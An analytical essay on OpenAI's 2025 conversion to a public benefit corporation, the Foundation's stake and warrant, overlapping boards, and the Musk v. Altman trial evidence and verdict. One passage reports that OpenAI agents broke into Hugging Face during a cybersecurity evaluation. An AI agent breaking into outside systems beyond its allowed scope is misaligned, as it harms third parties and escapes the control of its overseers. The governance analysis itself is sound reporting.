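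In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), argued for the exchange, stressing that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He said it would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks, but gave no timetable for spending the money. Nolan (2025) explained in Fortune's AI newsletter that the corporation could now issue traditional equity.

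The Foundation's share did improve during the negotiations. Not For Private Gain estimates that the stake under discussion in January 2025, reportedly worth about $30 billion, would have been 9 to 19 percent of the company. By September the figure was above $100 billion, according to Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025).

Critics replied that the nonprofit had given up something worth far more. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and considered more than $500 billion plausible. He reasoned that most of OpenAI's future profits had belonged to the nonprofit before the conversion. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he had argued earlier that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with over half the shares.

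OpenAI responds that independent financial advisers worked on the terms and that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The Foundation gets those shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at closing, so with the same number of shares it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI has called the additional equity "significant" without saying how much it would be.

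The disagreement is mostly about how likely enormous profits are. The old right to profits above the caps was worth little unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, while the new stake has value even if OpenAI is only large. Someone who expects AGI to earn trillions should be much more upset about the exchange than someone who doesn't. OpenAI's mission is based on the expectation that AGI is coming, so it is awkward for the company to defend the exchange by giving those profits a low value. But outsiders can't calculate the loss with much confidence without the details of the caps and the warrant.

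Not For Private Gain also objected that the warrant would reward the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. OpenAI's description weakens this objection a little, because the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so reaching the target early earns nothing extra. But the Foundation still gains from growth that its safety committee may have to slow.

### Overlapping boards

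When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the corporation's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He attends the corporation's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, sat on both boards. OpenAI agreed that by 28 October 2026 a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

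OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together. Critics think it undermines the whole arrangement. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Not For Private Gain argues more carefully that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the corporation, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means very little, because they would be supervising themselves.

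The board's firing of Altman in 2023 over concerns about his candour is an obvious problem for Weissman's claim about the past. The quick reversal of that decision suggests that formal control can fail under commercial pressure more than it suggests that nobody ever tried to use it.

The attorneys general left the overlap between the boards mostly in place and tried to manage it. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the mission-only rule applies to them on safety issues in both roles. OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked for details of any safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

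Except on safety, the directors' duties are weaker than before. The old structure legally required all of OpenAI's commercial activity to serve the nonprofit's mission. Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, called it "a bit disingenuous" to present the new form as a guarantee of good behaviour, because the requirements on public benefit corporations are mostly general and self-reported. OpenAI's conditions go further, and the attorneys general can enforce them. Whitmer thought the outcome was clearly better than the December plan, hard to call a great deal compared with the old structure, and a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been.

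### The commitments in 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, a little over a year after signing the memorandum. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

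The break-in falls within the subject of the 2025 promises, but the power that got the most attention, the right to halt releases, would not have stopped the agents because they were in a test. The committee's wider authority does apply, because it covers safety practices in "model development and deployment". Even so, inadequate safeguards alone would not prove that OpenAI broke the memorandum. California would need to show, for example, that the corporation bypassed the committee or that directors put shareholders' interests ahead of safety. The state can also sue on other grounds, because the memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation.

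The October dismissals relate less directly to the written terms. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

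The memorandum has no terms protecting employees who raise safety concerns and none on outside evaluators. OpenAI could therefore have treated the researchers badly without breaking any of its specific promises to California. The dismissals could still weaken the safety committee, which needs to hear about problems before it can act on them. Kolter is entitled to the information that the corporation's directors receive, but concerns that employees are afraid to raise may never reach the directors. However, the Foundation has a right to reasonable access to the corporation's employees, so the committee could ask them directly.

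## Evidence from the Musk v. Altman trial

A lawsuit by Elon Musk produced some of the most detailed public evidence of how OpenAI's board learned, or failed to learn, about problems at the company. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He started a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued in 2024. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, the same day Microsoft and OpenAI announced the end of exclusivity.

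Big Technology covered the case in newsletters on 27 April and 11 May and on its podcast on 8 May. Neither newsletter has a byline, and the first refers to Kantrowitz in the third person as "Alex", so their wording may not be his.

### What Musk wanted

Big Technology's *What Elon Musk and OpenAI's High-Profile Court Case Is Actually About* describes Musk's two claims. He alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had broken an agreement with its founders to operate as a charity, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had wrongly profited from this. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable mission, and he wanted OpenAI to operate entirely as a nonprofit again, without Altman or Brockman. OpenAI denied the allegations, said it had needed a new structure to recruit people and build AI systems, and countersued.

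The advisory jury would give a non-binding verdict on liability to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who would decide any payments herself. The trial covered only some of the claims in Musk's lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers had brought those forward because she saw a public interest in resolving them quickly, according to Local News Matters (2026).

The newsletter warned readers that they would hear a lot about the personality conflict, but it focused on the legal stakes. Kantrowitz gave personality more weight. *Musk vs. Altman*, an NPR report (Ruwitch, 2026), quotes him calling the lawsuit "part business case and part ego". He pointed out that Musk wanted the gains restored to the charity, not paid to himself, and said, "For Elon, pride matters more than money here." He also discussed the case on CNBC that morning.

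Musk's request shows that he wasn't after a payout, but pride isn't the only other possible motive. He owned a competitor to OpenAI, so he could have benefited greatly from a judgment that paid him nothing. Casey Newton, founder of the tech newsletter Platformer, told Ruwitch that the aim was "to try to stop OpenAI in its tracks". OpenAI's side pointed to Musk's $97.4 billion bid for its assets as a sign that he wanted control. On the 8 May podcast, one of the hosts suggested that Musk might want OpenAI to go public third, after SpaceX and Anthropic, with its reputation damaged by the trial.

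Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes a text, disclosed by OpenAI's lawyers, that better supports Kantrowitz's reading. The night before the trial, Musk raised a possible settlement with Brockman, who proposed that both sides drop their claims. Musk answered that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America".

### Microsoft's emails

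The 11 May newsletter and the podcast both highlighted emails from around 2018 in which Microsoft executives debated how much more to do for OpenAI. Nadella told colleagues that Musk was saying OpenAI was close to big AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical". He complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning an interchangeable supplier of AI chips. He also feared that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and bad-mouth Microsoft's cloud as it left.

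The quotations largely match those in GeekWire, a Seattle technology site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the case before the trial. The newsletter's label for the emails, "What Satya Nadella actually thought about Sam", is less accurate, because the executives were mostly discussing what OpenAI's work was worth to Microsoft.

The podcast hosts concluded from the emails that "everything is comms [communications] in the end". They thought Microsoft's executives were "just worried about how they look" while deciding on a multibillion-dollar investment. StationLM's transcript doesn't identify the speaker.

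Microsoft's interest in OpenAI was partly about publicity. In a 2016 slide deck, the company hoped that OpenAI would bring a "halo effect" to Azure's new chips. The hosts also read out Microsoft executive Jason Zander's worst case, in which OpenAI left for Amazon and bad-mouthed Microsoft, but they stopped before the end of his sentence. In the version printed by Sherwood News, it continues with OpenAI going on to "land with some big new innovation". Zander was worried about Amazon getting the technology as well as about bad publicity.

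A bigger problem with the hosts' reading is that it uses emails about an expensive cloud customer to explain an investment Microsoft made a year later, largely for other reasons. In 2017 Microsoft turned down OpenAI's request for a huge expansion of its computing power because of the cost, and OpenAI took the project to Google. In the later emails, Scott wrote that he would love to have OpenAI promoting Azure but was "not sure that alone is worth what they're asking". Microsoft did not invest until July 2019. A month earlier, Scott had told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models, and Nadella forwarded that email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. Hood expected the main financial return to come from Azure sales. She also noted that OpenAI's profit cap was larger than 90 percent of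 public companies, so she doubted it was "terribly constraining".

The newsletter left out the Microsoft email that probably mattered most to Musk's case. In the email, dated 7 March 2018, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew that it planned a commercial arm. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers cited the email as evidence that Microsoft knew, before it invested, that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission. Scott first discussed the email publicly when he testified in the trial's third week, according to GeekWire.

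The email shows that a senior Microsoft executive thought at the time that donors might object, which is much harder for Microsoft to explain away than the same suggestion from an outside commentator. It doesn't show that the donors were unaware of for-profit plans, however, and Musk in particular knew they were being discussed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that the founders had discussed for-profit structures in 2017. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that Musk had not objected to the idea but had insisted on control and most of the economic interest.

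Musk's lawyers had no reason to include that side of the story in their exhibits. GeekWire describes the documents as a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims. OpenAI's lawyers were just as selective when they disclosed his text to Brockman. Emails selected this way can be genuine and still give a misleading picture of a decision that took years.

### What the board knew

The podcast hosts read aloud the text messages between Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, with Roy reading Murati's part. On 19 November 2023, two days after the board fired him, Altman was trying to find out whether he could return. Murati told him things were "directionally very bad" and that the board wanted a new chief executive that night. In the messages, "rando twitch guy" refers to the new chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

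Commentators knew in 2023 that Microsoft had influence at OpenAI, but the texts, which became memes and even songs, show it in more detail. Altman told Murati that Nadella was anxious and that Microsoft was pressing for an update, and he asked whether he could pass on the news about his replacement. Two days later he was discussing possible new directors with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Scott's "strong, strong no" was to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, according to GeekWire, which reported on a less redacted version of the messages. Microsoft's executives were vetting individual candidates for the board even though the company had no vote at OpenAI.

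One of the hosts admitted wondering at first what the texts had to do with Musk's case, but decided that "it's all about the structure" and that "the structure is still not settled". On 8 May, the structure was unsettled in the narrow sense that Musk was asking a court to undo the conversion. But messages from 2023 are not enough to show that OpenAI's governance is unstable, because OpenAI has since replaced the structure it had then.

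The trial produced little of that evidence. Gonzalez Rogers restricted questions about the 2025 restructuring because it happened after Musk sued, and she disallowed most questions to Nadella and Bret Taylor about the attorneys general, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nobody at the trial could show whether the OpenAI Foundation could replace the company's directors if staff and investors resisted, as they did in 2023.

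Sutskever's testimony shows how strong that resistance was. He had prepared a report for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. He voted to fire Altman, then voted five days later to reinstate him because, he testified, he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

The testimony about safety is more uneven. According to Big Technology, Murati said Altman had told her that GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced in November 2023, did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board. That would be serious if Altman was trying to avoid a required review, but the newsletter doesn't include his response or explain the rules that applied. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, testified that the company had been focused on research and that people could talk about AGI safety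 there, but that it had become more focused on products. This is one employee's impression, though OpenAI did disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024.

Former director Helen Toner's account, that the board often learned of major developments from Twitter, is the best supported of the three. In sworn depositions, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, both said they learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the board about the release.

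Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, so they had reason to remember his conduct unfavourably. Altman had as much reason to play down the episode, but even he didn't claim to have told them.

### Nadella on the witness stand

The podcast also carried a prediction that Nadella would "fully throw OpenAI under the bus". When he testified three days later, on 11 May, he did not. His harshest phrase, "amateur city", described the board's handling of Altman's firing. He called the investment a "win-win" and said he was proud that Microsoft had taken the risk. As he left, he gave Brockman a friendly tap on the shoulder.

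The hosts had correctly noticed that Microsoft was moving away from OpenAI. But they seem to have given too little weight to Microsoft being a defendant, accused of aiding and abetting the breach of charitable trust. If Nadella had told the jury that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, he would have helped Musk's case against his own company and criticized a business Microsoft had invested in.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, got more revealing evidence from an email that Nadella wrote in April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. Nadella did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella was thus worried about depending on OpenAI 19 months before Altman's firing,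 which Suleyman later described as the trigger for Microsoft to build its own models. Gates had argued even earlier, in 2019, that Microsoft should "just do our own", according to Nadella's deposition.

The email is also hard to reconcile with the idea that everything was comms. So is Microsoft's projection of a $92 billion return, which came out at the trial, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*

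Nadella defended the arrangement as commercial from the beginning. He said Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing in the hope of promotional benefits, and later negotiated the best terms it could for its shareholders while risking its money. He added that others had declined to invest, according to Quartz (2026). In a report carried by AM 870 The Answer, Cornell Tech professor Karan Girotra agreed that OpenAI had been a risky investment in its early years. The emails make Nadella's account sound a little too heroic, though, since Microsoft had turned down a bigger deal in 2017.

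His account also leaves out how Microsoft's funding affected OpenAI. Murati's notes from 2022 recorded that the goal people at the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott considered this target necessary to justify the next investment. This is good evidence that Microsoft's funding pushed a nonprofit-controlled laboratory towards sales. It does not prove that anyone broke the law, because a charity can own a business that needs revenue.

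In recorded testimony, Microsoft executive Michael Wetter put the company's total revenue from its relationship with OpenAI at roughly $9.5 billion. Microsoft's annual report later gave a much higher figure for the year to June 2026 alone, so the figure the jury heard may have been out of date or excluded some revenue.

Kantrowitz wrote in November 2023 that Microsoft had won big by hiring Altman. Nadella later said in his deposition that the hire "was definitely not my preferred thing" and that he mainly wanted to keep OpenAI's people from going to competitors. Microsoft had estimated that absorbing them would cost roughly $25 billion. Kantrowitz could not have known this when he wrote. Nadella testified after Altman's return to OpenAI had worked out well for Microsoft, so he may have remembered more reluctance than he felt, but the estimated cost makes his account believable.

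### The verdict and the appeal

In closing arguments on 14 May, Molo told the jury that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to prioritise AI safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, so they never reached that dispute. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether anyone had been unjustly enriched.

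Neither Big Technology newsletter mentions a deadline. The second describes Altman's testimony as likely to be the most critical, and the podcast hosts thought emotional appeals to the jury would matter a lot. The jurors may have had to judge Musk's credibility to decide what he knew and when, but they did not have to decide whether he was right about OpenAI.

The outcome also left open whether there are limits on an organisation's freedom to change course when people have invested in it because it promised to operate in a socially responsible way. Jill Fisch, a professor of business law at the University of Pennsylvania, had raised this question with Ruwitch before the trial.

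Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, because "creating a precedent to loot charities" would harm charitable giving, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judgment sets no such precedent, because dismissing a case as filed too late does not approve OpenAI's conduct. An appeal would probably have to start by challenging the jury's finding that Musk sued too late, which Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported. Even if Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be more proceedings in the trial court. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a Ninth Circuit ruling.
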